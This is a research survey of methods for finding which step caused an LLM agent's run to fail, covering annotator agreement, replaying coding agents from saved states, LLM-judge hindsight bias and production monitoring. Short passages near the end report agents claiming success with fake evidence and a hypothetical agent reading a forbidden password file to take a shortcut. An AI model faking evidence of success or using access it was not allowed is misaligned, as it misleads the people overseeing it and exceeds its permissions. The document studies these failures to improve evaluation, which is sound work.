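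The earliest error is at step 9, but it did no harm. Who&When looks for the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and human annotators who applied that definition to this run chose step 25. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point after which failure is inevitable. That is probably step 45, because until then the agent could have admitted that the partial upgrade was impossible.

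Each answer suggests a different fix. A developer who looks at step 25 would make the agent check the cabin rule before offering an upgrade, while one who looks at step 45 might add a rule about when to stop retrying and reconsider the plan.

Read literally, Who&When's definition would not select step 25 either. It assumes that the agents make no more mistakes after the corrected step. If the agent had searched properly at step 9 and made no later mistakes, the run would also have succeeded. The first mistake in a solvable task therefore always qualifies, even if it is trivial.

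Annotators avoid this result by judging which mistake mattered, and Qi and colleagues told theirs to ignore errors that the agent later repaired. The alternative is to correct one step and let the agent choose the steps that follow, but the only way to find out what it would do is to restart it.

Inevitability has the opposite problem, since an agent can usually correct a mistake until it submits its answer. Chen and colleagues therefore consider each agent's role. If an agent whose job is to check the work misses an error, they blame the check. If a second agent had reviewed and approved the outage report, the step at fault would still be decision 12 under Who&When's definition, but it would be the review under Chen and colleagues' definition.

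*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mixes two ideas. It aims to find where a run first becomes irreversibly misdirected, but it formally defines that point as the earliest step whose correction would reverse the failure.

Wang and colleagues give an idea of how often the choice of definition matters. They had Claude read 88 Who&When runs and mark the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Claude chose the same step as the human experts in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier choices were usually plans or lists of facts that already contained the wrong assumption. In most of the 11 later cases, the agents had repaired the error the experts blamed, and a different error caused the failure.

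No person annotated the same runs under this definition, so some of the differences may be Claude's mistakes. But the results suggest that an early fault rarely makes failure inevitable. In 68 of the study's 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run ended, and the agents acted on it in only seven of those.

### How far people agree

Even with a shared definition, people find it hard to identify the step behind a failure. Who&When's three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those cases until they reached a consensus. Chen and colleagues' annotators worked independently, and their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

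Qi and colleagues had three people label each run. On customer-service tasks like the airline booking, the annotators agreed closely (kappa = 0.91). The coding runs were much longer, at about 120 steps. The researchers started with 110 of these and kept only the 86 in which at least two annotators had chosen the same step. For those 86, they report a kappa of 0.67 and say that two annotators agreed 66.7% of the time.

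That figure makes it possible to work out how the votes fell. A run in which all three annotators agree contributes 100% to the average, and a run in which only two agree contributes a third, because one of the three possible pairs matches. If u is the share of unanimous runs:

u + (1 − u) / 3 = 0.667, so u = 0.5

All three annotators agreed on the step in about 43 of the 110 runs, only two agreed in another 43, and no two agreed in the remaining 24. Across all the runs, pairs of annotators chose the same step only about 52% of the time. A developer who has to repair the agent can't leave out the 24 disputed runs the way a benchmark can.

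The annotators may also have agreed partly because they saw the same suggestions from three models, which had each proposed a step before annotation began. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proposals matched the final label in 76.8% of the customer-service runs, compared with 52.5% when the researchers later tested it as a judge. The model had more information the first time, including which requirements the agent had failed to meet, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from annotators following its proposals.

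Jin and colleagues needed more labels than people could easily supply, so they had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 vote on 1,496 failed runs. The vote settled 1,112 of them, and people reviewed the other 384. The researchers used these labels to train ReCast, a small network that picks the decisive step from a language model's internal activity as the model processes the log.

Having LLM judges vote is cheap, but they tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.5, one of the models that voted, matched the human label in only 45.2% of the assembled-team runs in CatchBench. ReCast, which was trained on the vote, matched the human label in 45.4% of almost the same runs. The training seems to have brought ReCast level with GPT-5.5, but not beyond it.

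### What a score against these labels means

A judge that scores far above chance has some ability to find where runs go wrong. If two judges read the same logs, a large difference between their scores is informative, but a small one is not. For example, Liao and colleagues' lead of 3.45 points over the best earlier method on Magentic-One is a difference of two runs.

When a judge scores low, its answers that differ from the experts' may still be useful, since it may have named the plan that contained the error when the experts named the step that carried it out. A match doesn't prove that correcting the step would have saved the run, because the experts made that judgment by reading the log.

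Planting an error makes it more certain which agent and step caused a failure. For a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, researchers inserted mistakes into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. After training on other planted mistakes from the same benchmark, ReCast found 91.4% of them, about twice its score on the natural failures in Who&When. The runs with planted mistakes were short, averaging about six steps, and planted mistakes may have recognisable features that natural ones lack.

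Another check is whether a diagnosis helps the agent succeed. Qi and colleagues gave an agent advice based on a diagnosis of each failed run and let it try the task again. TrajDebug, their method, lists the errors in a run, discards those that the agent repaired or that had no effect, and chooses among the rest. The reported success rates imply these totals for the 57 tasks that the agent had failed:

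| Source of the advice | Tasks solved on the second attempt |
|---|---|
| TrajDebug | 28 |
| One prompt asking for the decisive step | 24 |
| General reflection on the run | 20 |

Some tasks would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without any advice. On the labelled customer-service runs, TrajDebug identified the right step 52.8% of the time, versus 42.8% for a single prompt to the same model. That ten-point advantage came with only four more solved tasks, so advice can evidently help even when the diagnosis misses the exact step.

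### When the type of failure is enough

A coarser alternative is to sort failures by type. MAST, a 2025 classification, includes types such as repeating a step, stopping too early and verifying a result incorrectly. Its collection has 1,642 traces, with labels from people and models. TRAIL, also from 2025, has 148 traces in which people labelled the errors.

Failure types are useful for counting, but failures of the same type can need different repairs. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 runs. The trouble started with a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in another 16, and a garbled handover between agents in six. The other six began with misread information or a faulty task description. A verifier that checks the source of every fact would catch many of the inventions, but it would not detect that the agents were answering the wrong question.

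Coarser labels are not necessarily more reliable. Qi and colleagues' annotators also classified each decisive error by what it contradicted, such as the instructions or something the agent had already learned. On the customer-service runs, their kappa was only 0.41 for this classification, compared with 0.91 for identifying the step where the error occurred.

Knowing the type of failure is enough when every case needs the same repair. For example, a text search found all 26 content-filter crashes, and the developers could handle the provider's error in one place without deciding which agent had gone wrong earlier. The same could be true for the online shop if, in many of its failed reports, an agent blamed the first suspect without examining the others. Nobody would then have to find the equivalent of decision 12 in each trace.

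## Restarting coding agents to test whether the blamed step mattered

Someone who blames a step for a failed run is predicting that the run would have gone better without it. Researchers can test that prediction by restoring the files and the conversation as they stood just before and just after the step, letting the agent continue many times from each point, and counting how often it succeeds. If it succeeds as often from after the step as from before it, the step did no measurable harm.

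In one experiment, about two thirds of the steps that LLM judges blamed for failed coding runs had not lowered the agent's chance of success. Restarting the agent to test a blamed step is expensive, though, and often can't single out one step either.

### The prefix value

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, call the agent's chance of success from a given point the prefix value. If h(t) is the history of the run up to and including step t, and the agent may take B steps in total:

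V(t) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from h(t) with B − t steps left

An agent's choices are partly random, so continuations from the same point turn out differently. If 5 of 20 continuations succeed, the estimated prefix value is 0.25. The drop at a step is the value just before it minus the value just after it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) had already proposed resampling a single step and measuring how outcomes shift, but validated this only on synthetic cases.

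Suppose the online shop could recreate its outage and let the agent continue from six points:

| After decision | 0 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the true cause | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Drop since the previous point | – | −0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The first five decisions helped slightly, so their drop is negative. Decision 12 removed most of the agent's chance of success, but not all of it, because the agent could still have gone back to the reporting job.

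The drops add up to 0.60, the chance the agent started with. This is true of any failed run, because every value between the first and the last is subtracted once and added once:

(V(0) − V(1)) + (V(1) − V(2)) + … + (V(T−1) − V(T)) = V(0) − V(T)

V(T) is 0 after the final step T of a failed run, so the total loss over the run is V(0). Several steps can share responsibility for the failure, and dividing a step's drop by V(0) gives its share of the loss. Decision 12's share is 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%.

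### Sudden and gradual losses

Shen and colleagues tested a coding agent, which used the model Qwen3.6-27B, on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. A fix counted as successful if it passed the project's own tests. The agent attempted each task eight times, with up to 100 steps per attempt, and succeeded in 68% of attempts.

The agent solved 77 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. On a task the agent can't solve, a mistake can't lower its chance of success, and its rare failures on an easy task are weak evidence of where it usually goes wrong. The researchers therefore chose failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times.

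To restore a state, their software repeated the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the original environment and checked that the outputs and changed files matched. The agent then continued eight times from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. Where the value fell sharply between two of these points, the researchers also tested the steps in between. They then ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. Producing the curves for 47 failed runs took 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 per run.

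In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop in the success rate made up at least half of the total loss. In one of these runs, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. When restarted after step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6, it ran a harmless file search because it had wrongly decided that the bug was in a different class. When restarted after that step, it succeeded in 0 of 32. Three judges blamed step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. A fourth blamed step 49, a test run that passed.

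The other 30 runs lost their chance of success gradually. In one, the agent was fixing a bug in SymPy, an algebra library. When restarted from step 5, it succeeded in 6 of 8 continuations. Its chance of success then disappeared over about twenty steps as it pursued a wrong idea. Two judges blamed step 34, where it applied the wrong fix, but the chance was already gone by then.

In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, so a reviewer who examined only the edits would usually have started too late.

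### Where the judges put the blame

Four OpenAI models read each run and named the earliest error, or answered that there was none. Shen and colleagues compared the models' 188 answers with the curves. They also located a point of no return, after which they could be 95% confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15%. Twenty-four continuations without a success were enough for that level of confidence.

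| Where the judge put the first error | Answers |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |
| No error found | 26 |

Measurement error partly explains why only seven answers matched. In simulated repeats, the researchers' procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time. Even a judge that always named the true step would therefore have matched the measured one in only about 50 of 188 answers, though that is still far more than seven.

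In a more direct test, which doesn't depend on finding the largest drop, the researchers took 95 of the steps that judges had blamed and ran at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each one. The success rate did not fall at 64 of the steps, fell by less than 20 percentage points at 27, and fell by more than that at the other four.

Sixteen continuations are too few to reliably detect a small drop in the agent's chance of success. If a step cut that chance from 35% to 25%, the two counts would show no drop about a third of the time. The judges may therefore have found some minor mistakes that the test missed, but they rarely found a major one. Six of the runs also began with an estimated chance of 12% or less, so no step could lower it by much. Without those runs, at least 63% of the blamed steps would still show no drop.

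The labels were better than random guesses. The step that GPT-6 Astra named, together with its two neighbours, accounted for 16% of a run's loss on average, compared with 4% for a random step.

A person with a software engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs, mixed with ten successful ones, without knowing which had failed. The person blamed a step in 23 of the failed runs, but only two of those steps were at the largest drop. Ten of those 23 steps had enough continuations on both sides to test, and five of the ten showed no drop. These numbers are too small to show whether the person was better than the judges at finding losses.

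The person blamed a step in only one of the ten successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each found an error in eight, although their instructions defined an error as something that contributes to a wrong outcome. The coding agents may well have made mistakes in those runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which examines command-line coding agents, reports that successful runs also contain errors, and that they differ from failed runs in whether the agent recovers.

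The same thing happened with a second agent, which ran on the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B. Across 60 failed runs, 63% of the tested labels were at steps with no drop, and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step. The two GPT-6 judges found errors in all ten of this agent's successful runs.

### Abandoning a run and starting over

A system that detected a run going wrong could abandon it and restart the task with the steps it had left. Shen and colleagues calculated how often the first agent would succeed under different rules for when to restart. Their measured restart point is the first step at which restarting has a chance of success at least 10 percentage points higher than continuing.

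| When to start over | Success on failed runs | Success on all runs of these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| At the step GPT-6.1 Sol blamed | 32% | 40% |
| At the step OpenAI o3 blamed | 12% | 41% |
| Always after step 10 | 37% | 37% |

Starting over at the step a judge blamed lowered overall success by 3 to 8 points, depending on the judge. The drop came from successful runs that the judge would have abandoned. On the failed runs alone, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels did slightly better than the measured restart points. The calculation assumes that the rule based on those measured points never abandons a successful run.

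Always starting over after step 10, without any diagnosis, rescued even more of the failed runs. An agent's success after a fresh start is therefore weak evidence that a judge found the cause of the failure. The important things are to start over early and to leave good runs alone. A live system also couldn't use the measured rule as it stands, because measuring a curve takes hundreds of continuations. The 57% is better read as an estimate of how much a reliable early warning would help.

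The researchers also actually restarted the agent in the 30 of 47 failed runs that had a restart point. The agent made eight attempts per run, each limited to the steps that would have been left. It succeeded in 39% of the 240 attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

In 13 of those 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0, so starting over was the same as continuing. These runs appeared to have a better alternative only because the agent's original eight attempts at the task had been lucky. In the per-run results, its fresh attempts from step 0 succeeded 26% of the time, against an estimated 27% for continuing. The whole benefit came from the other 17 runs, which were already under way at the restart point. Starting over raised their success rate from about 25% to 49%.

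### A study that found no decisive steps

He, Shi and colleagues (2026) used the same idea in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* and could not confirm that any single step mattered. Their agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.5, only had to find the files that needed changing to fix a bug. The researchers ran 1,901 continuations from 190 points in 38 tasks, which took 12.7 hours.

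About ten of the 190 estimated effects were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. None remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

The two experiments differed in ways that would make steps look less important in the second:

| | Fixing bugs (Shen and colleagues) | Finding files (He and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
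| Outcome | The tests pass or fail | Share of the right files that the agent names |
| Agent's success rate before selection | 68% | 94% |
| Runs selected | Failures on tasks the agent sometimes solves | Tasks with several files to find |
| Continuations per estimate | 8, rising to 32 around large drops | 8 |

An agent that almost always succeeds rarely makes a mistake that matters. At half of the points in the file study, all the continuations ended with the same score, so no nearby step could have shown an effect.

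With eight continuations, the study could also detect only very large effects. For a pass-or-fail outcome, a drop in success would be significant at the 5% level only if it went from eight out of eight to three out of eight or lower. A lone effect among 190 tests would remain significant after the correction for multiple tests only if success fell from eight to zero. The share of files found is a somewhat more sensitive measure than pass or fail, but the study could still easily have missed a step that halved the agent's chance of success. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not rule out decisive steps.

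Shen and colleagues probably overstate some of their drops, because they searched each run for its largest drop and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too large. The final choice had at least 32 continuations on both sides in only 13 of the 47 runs.

In these studies, the task mattered more than any particular step. In the file study, the task a continuation belonged to explained 64% of the remaining variation in how unpredictable the outcomes were, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Position in the run explained almost none of it. In the bug study, 105 of the 150 tasks ended the same way in all eight attempts. If an agent fails the same tasks every time, searching each trace for the step that caused the failure is probably a waste of effort.

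### How hindsight moves the blame

He and colleagues also tested whether judges blame different steps when they know what happened next. GPT-5.5 judged 70 runs twice, once with only the first 60% of the trace and once with the whole trace and the outcome. With the whole trace, it blamed a later step in 59 runs, the same step in ten and an earlier step in one. On average, the blamed step moved from 21% of the way through the run to 75%.

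Part of this shift was unavoidable, since a judge can't pick a step it hasn't seen. If a judge picked steps at random, its average choice would move from 30% to 50% of the way through the trace once it saw the rest. The actual shift was 54 points, so hindsight probably explains much of it. Two other judge models also chose later steps on a smaller set of runs. But only 19 of the 70 runs had failed, and in a successful search, the step that reveals the right file may deserve the importance the judge gave it.

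A step's causal effect is hard to judge because later steps are partly consequences of it. Suppose that at decision 12, the outage agent examines only one program in half of its runs and both programs in the other half. It then writes down the wrong diagnosis in 80% of the runs where it examined one program and 20% of the runs where it examined both. Every run with the wrong diagnosis fails, and every other run succeeds. Examining only one program therefore raises the failure rate from 20% to 80%.

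All the runs that contain the wrong diagnosis fail, whatever the agent did at decision 12. Among these runs, that decision therefore appears to make no difference, and the written diagnosis appears to be the cause. A judge who reads the whole trace is in a similar position, because the trace already contains the wrong diagnosis.

Selecting runs by what happened later can also create false correlations. If an agent examined both programs and still reached the wrong diagnosis, something else must have misled it, such as a confusing log message. Among runs with the wrong diagnosis, confusing messages will therefore be more common when the agent was careful, even if care and confusing messages are unrelated across all runs. Statisticians call this collider bias. Prefix values avoid it because they average over many possible futures instead of relying on the one that happened.

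Hindsight doesn't explain all the misplaced blame in the bug study. OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.5 mostly blamed steps after the largest drop, as He and colleagues would predict. But GPT-6.1 Sol blamed an earlier step 23 times and a later one 20 times. It often picked a step that looked like a mistake but had done no harm.

Seeing later steps can also correct a judgment. In an example from *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an agent has to heat a mug and first opens the microwave. The classifier Jev initially gave that step a low score, but raised it to 0.66 when it was shown the agent heating the mug, and to 0.76 when it was shown the whole trace. A judge may need later steps to understand the purpose of an earlier one, even though seeing them makes it harder to estimate how much the earlier step mattered.

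### Testing a repair for less

Most of the 331 continuations per run go into searching for the drop. Leaving out the extra continuations around the drop would roughly halve the total, but the simulated procedure then found the exact step only 16% of the time instead of 28%. Starting the search at a judge's label saved almost no continuations because the label was rarely in the right place.

Testing a proposed repair is much cheaper. In Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a model reads a failed run from a simulated retailer's back office, picks one step and supplies a different action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It also continues five times with the original action, to allow for the chance that the agent would have recovered anyway:

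repair score = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The test runs ten continuations per diagnosis. Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, at 51 points, although the differences between models could be due to chance. The agents had almost never recovered on their own, so these models were finding useful corrections.

This is compatible with the judges' poor results on prefix values, because a good place to repair a run isn't necessarily the place where it went wrong. In the outage, replacing decision 20 with an instruction to open the reporting job's log might save the run, even though the agent lost most of its chance of success at decision 12. That repair is enough for a developer who only wants to get the failed run working again, but preventing the next failure requires knowing about decision 12.

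A model that is good at repairing failed runs can still be a poor supervisor of live ones. Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs in progress and decide whether to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failed runs but the worst of the five at supervising live ones. The outcome of a live run is still unknown, so a supervisor can also do damage by interfering with a run that would have succeeded.

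### What replay can't measure

Replay requires a run that researchers can reproduce. Shen and colleagues reproduced 74% of the coding runs they tried. Most of the others produced outputs that changed each time, such as random tokens. An agent that emails customers or works on a live outage is harder to replay, because researchers can't unsend the emails or recreate the same traffic.

A restored state can be incomplete even if it looks identical to the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from a test environment whose tools fail at random. The saved files matched exactly, but the saved states omitted the random-number generator's position. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. Saving the generator's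 position as well eliminated all of these divergences.

An average over many continuations can still be valid when restarted runs hit different random tool failures than the original, because those failures are among the futures it should cover, but a missing file or a lost part of the conversation would make it invalid. Researchers therefore need to check that the restart matches the original in the ways their conclusion depends on.

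A prefix value also applies only to the agent and step limit used to measure it. A stronger agent might easily recover from a step that makes a weaker one fail, so a curve for last month's version may not apply to this month's. When Shen and colleagues repeated part of the measurement for ten runs with the full 100 steps available from every point, the largest drop moved later in four of them. Some drops that had looked like late mistakes had happened because the agent ran out of steps.

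Finally, a step can be wrong without making success less likely. *trajectory-judge* (2026) examines whether judges notice faults in the process that leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A coding agent might read a password file it should not open and then fix the bug correctly. Its prefix value would not fall, and it would rise if the password let the agent take a forbidden shortcut.

Once a run can no longer succeed, no later step can lower its prefix value. *Failure as a Process* reports that in 26% of the failed runs it examined, the agent claimed success with fake evidence, starting at about the point where the run became unrecoverable. The prefix value would assign none of the loss to these fabrications, so an evaluator who cares about honesty has to look for them separately.

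## One agent in production measured at four levels

A company can't restart a real customer's conversation to find out which step mattered, but it can watch what the customer does next. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) studied customers' next actions for SharpInsight, an agent that answers business-analysis questions in Chinese. Depending on the mode, it chats, gives short answers or spends about 15 minutes writing a long report. Both researchers are on the team that operates SharpInsight.

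### The same failures at four levels

A turn is one user message and the agent's answer. Ren and Ahn first removed the 16.1% of turns that did not come from real use, such as clicks on suggested prompts. Long reports requested through those prompts came from a cache and almost never failed, so including them would have overstated the agent's performance. This left 8,537 turns from 4,393 conversations and 1,136 users.

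| Level | What the operators record | What they found | Question only this level answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operation (one model or tool call) | Type and order of operations, and any that are missing | Ordinary chat answers failed 15.7% of the time without a thinking step and 0.0% with one | Which operation broke? |
| Turn | Response time, delivery of the answer, a checklist of its contents | 3.6% of turns failed | Did the user get an answer? |
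| Conversation | Repeated requests, restated context, users giving up | 5.6% of conversations contained a failed turn | What did the user go through? |
| Continued use | Return visits, time until the return, requests made again | 10.3% of users met a failure | Did the result hold up? |

A turn fails if the agent does not deliver its answer, for instance because the text is empty or cut off. The outage report would count as a success, since it arrived complete.

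The share grows at each level because one failed turn marks the whole conversation, and the user, as affected. If turns failed independently, five turns would include at least one failure about 17% of the time (1 − 0.964⁵). The average user had 7.5 turns, which would give a 24% chance of at least one failure. The actual share of users affected was 10.3%, probably because failures cluster and a few heavy users account for many of the turns. About 307 failed turns affected roughly 117 users, an average of 2.6 each.

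Developers who want to know how often the agent fails need the 3.6%, while a manager who wants to know how many customers had trouble needs the 10.3%. The figure for users rises the longer the operators keep counting, even if the agent stays the same, so a monthly figure can't be compared with a quarterly one.

All three percentages may be too low. In a sample that language models also checked, the operators' automatic rules raised no false alarms but caught only a third of the failures.

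### What users do after a failure

After a failed turn, the user's next message repeated the request 51.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% after a successful one. When a whole conversation ended in failure, the user's next conversation repeated the request in 38.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% otherwise.

These repeats can mislead an operator who takes return visits as a sign of satisfaction, because users were more likely to return within a week after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%). When Ren and Ahn stopped counting repeated requests as returns, the rates became 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success, a difference that could be due to chance. They acknowledge that the new definition partly produces this reversal, because it removes the visits that failures cause.

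In the outage, the first three levels would probably have shown nothing wrong. Every query ran, the report arrived, and checkout recovered. The problem would have appeared only when the engineer asked about the same failure the next afternoon. The shop could learn from her second request that the first report had not solved the problem, but not that the agent went wrong at decision 12.

For 107 conversations, the operators also had language models check the answers' contents, the user's experience and the agent's compliance with its instructions. At least one check flagged 55 of these conversations, but technical monitoring flagged only six of those. Ren and Ahn conclude that technical monitoring alone would miss 89% of problem conversations. However, the sample had extra difficult cases, and no person confirmed that the other 49 were real problems. In 27 of the 55, the only warning came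 from the user's behaviour, such as repeating a request.

### Why there is no overall score

Ren and Ahn report each kind of measurement separately instead of combining them into a weighted total. Their reason comes from research on employees, who tend to neglect whatever their employer doesn't reward. A developer judged on a weighted total could likewise raise it by improving the easiest component and letting another get worse. To pass their proposed release test, a new version must not be significantly worse on any component.

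Their own checklist shows what an average can hide. A judge that read 20 long reports in full gave these pass rates:

| Checklist item | Reports that passed |
|---|---|
| Answers the task | 90% |
| Reaches a conclusion | 100% |
| Is concrete | 100% |
| Is actionable | 100% |
| Contains no contradictions | 5% |

The average is 79%, although 19 of the 20 reports contradicted themselves. A report of perhaps 10,000 characters fails the last item if it contains a single contradiction, and Ren and Ahn give no examples to show how serious the contradictions were. Even so, the perfect score for actionability is clearly not enough to approve a report.

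The judge had initially missed the contradictions because it received only the beginning and end of each long report, typically about 6% of the text. When it saw only those excerpts, 90% of the same reports passed the last item. A detailed checklist did not help until the judge could read the whole text.

Splitting the judgment into checklist items may have made it somewhat more consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an intraclass correlation of 0.86 on the checklist score and 0.81 when they rated answers directly from 1 to 5. However, the checklist score left out items on which the two models agreed poorly, which gave it an advantage. Both models also come from Anthropic and may share mistakes, and the operators have no human labels to compare them with.

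The measurements are not yet very sensitive to changes in the agent. Ren and Ahn split the users into two random halves 4,000 times, so any apparent difference between the halves was a false alarm. When they treated every turn as independent, at least one of seven measures raised a false alarm in 98% of the splits. Grouping turns by user and adjusting the thresholds reduced this to 4.5%. With these safeguards, the failure rate would have to rise by 3.2 points, nearly doubling, for the test to detect the change 80% of the time. The operators have not yet released any of their proposed repairs, so it is unknown whether measuring four levels will improve the agent.

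### Do better local decisions lead to better outcomes?

Most repairs change a local decision, such as which tool to use or when to stop, in the hope that more tasks will succeed. Tasks with good local work do tend to succeed more often. In *Imaging-101* (2026), a test of scientific coding, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.8% of the tasks for which it had a correct plan and 14.3% of the others. The gap was smaller for individual functions, with 46.2% of tasks completed when they were correct and 25.0% when they were not. Task difficulty may explain part of both gaps, since easy tasks are simpler to plan, code and complete.

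A stronger test is to replace one part of an agent and measure the effect. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, reviewed 348 studies that did this. Of these, 222 measured local decisions, and 142 of those also measured success on whole tasks. But a paper that reports both measurements may have taken them from different experiments, tasks or versions of the agent, so it doesn't necessarily show that the same change produced both results.

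A replacement can also change more than the decision. In Outcome Monitors, a monitor warned agents about faults and told them which tools could help them recover. The number of workflows they completed rose from 35 to 90 out of 320. The recovery information evidently helped, since removing it reduced completions from 43 to 30 out of 114. Better timing might have added little, since agents completed 32 of 114 workflows when the warnings were moved to other moments, compared with 33 with the original timing. The study did not test whether the monitor chose the right workflows to interrupt.

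Zhang and Chang examined 94 results from 42 studies more closely. Only 33 compared agents that carried out whole tasks, and only nine of those clearly kept everything that followed the decision the same. In two of the nine, the local measure improved while the task result got worse. For example, SchemaRouter was better at selecting data fields (an F1 of 0.75 versus 0.59), but the agent's answers were less accurate (56% versus 71%). Zhang and Chang selected the results by hand, so these counts don't show how common such reversals are.

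A local score can also improve because it covers different cases. BoR, a method that gives an agent a shortlist of tools, raised the share of correct choices from 87.1% to 93.1% among cases where the right tool was on the list, but overall accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.7%. If overall accuracy is the chance that the right tool is listed times the chance that the agent then chooses it, the new lists contained the right tool 77% of the time, compared with 84% before.

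Even an equally good intervention can help one agent and harm another. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without it, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Suppose a warning rescues 30% of failing runs and ruins 10% of good ones. If an agent fails 40% of the time, the warning raises its success rate by 6 percentage points (12 gained, 6 lost). If an agent fails only 10% of the time, the warning lowers its success rate by 6 points (3 gained, 9 lost), because there are fewer runs to rescue and more to ruin.

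*When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) reports that additional training made customer support models better at predicting the next action when they were given a correct conversation history. But when they had to continue from their own earlier actions, no model completed a workflow that required tools. This test accepted only the exact tool calls in its reference answers, so it may have rejected some valid solutions, but it also exposed the models to their own mistakes, as real use would.

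### Anthropic's advice on outcomes and judges

Anthropic's 2026 guidance favours grading outcomes over paths and defines an outcome as the state the agent leaves behind, which may differ from what the agent tells the user. A booking agent succeeds if the reservation is in the airline's database, and a message saying "your flight has been booked" is not enough. The guidance also recommends partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

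These two recommendations are compatible because a grader can give partial credit for intermediate results without prescribing every step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) suggests checking long tasks at a few points where something specific should have changed. This would work well for the refund, but less well for the outage, where the agent read logs but changed nothing before recommending the rollback.

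The two documents appear to conflict on how many judge calls to use. In 2025, Anthropic tried using several judges to grade the parts of a research report and found that one call with one prompt was the most consistent and the closest to human judgment. The 2026 guidance says it can help to grade each dimension with a separate judge. Neither document gives figures, and the later one doesn't explain the change, although the two share an author.

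The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the single call in 2025 still covered five criteria: factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Anthropic was comparing different numbers of calls, not detailed criteria with a general impression. The 2025 finding also came from one system, whereas the 2026 guidance covers many kinds of agent. The single-call method worked especially well on questions with a clear answer.

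In later experiments, Rao and Callison-Burch found almost no difference in accuracy between one call and several, while Sunkavalli found that separate calls reduced the halo effect. One call is therefore a reasonable starting point when a team needs only a pass-or-fail verdict. The 2026 guidance also recommends calibrating LLM judges against human experts.

### Checking in stages

Few teams have the resources to examine every decision in every run. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* recommends first measuring whether the agent met the user's goal, then examining individual steps in the workflows that fail most often. SharpInsight's operators similarly check all traffic with automatic rules and a sample of it with language models. Neither source compares this kind of staged system with fully checking every run, but other studies have tested some of the stages.

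Rules that take little compute can help decide which runs to read. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) used rules to look for signs such as repeated tool calls, failed actions and rephrased requests in customer-service conversations. Three experts judged 82% of the selected runs useful for improving the agent, compared with 54% of randomly chosen runs. Choosing long conversations achieved 74%, and its difference from 82% could be due to chance. The rules also miss answers that are fluent but wrong, like the outage report.

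Adding one call to a judge model per run catches more failures than rules alone. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, found that rules flagged 57% and 31% of the failed runs in two collections. With one call to GPT-5-mini, their system flagged 98% and 90%, at about a sixth of the cost of a method that makes several calls. Every run in the test had failed, so the results don't show how many successful runs the judge would flag. A company whose agent usually succeeds would need to know that before using the judge on all its traffic.

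The next stage is to look more closely at failures and uncertain cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) runs a judge several times on each subgoal of a task. If the judge's verdicts are inconsistent or show that the agent missed the subgoal, a second procedure identifies the specific error and groups it with similar ones. Adding the identified errors to the agent's instructions improved some of its scores by up to 8 to 10%. *Agent Gym* (2026) similarly runs a check two more times when the first result suggests that the agent broke a rule.

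Running a judge again can't expose a mistake it makes every time. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of customer-service episodes when run twice. Yet it passed 92.3% of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark's own scoring had failed. Comparing two different kinds of evaluator would have sent those cases for review, while rerunning the same judge would have missed nearly all of them. The benchmark's scoring may also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from the same benchmark that Claude Opus 4.5 officially failed, although it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result.

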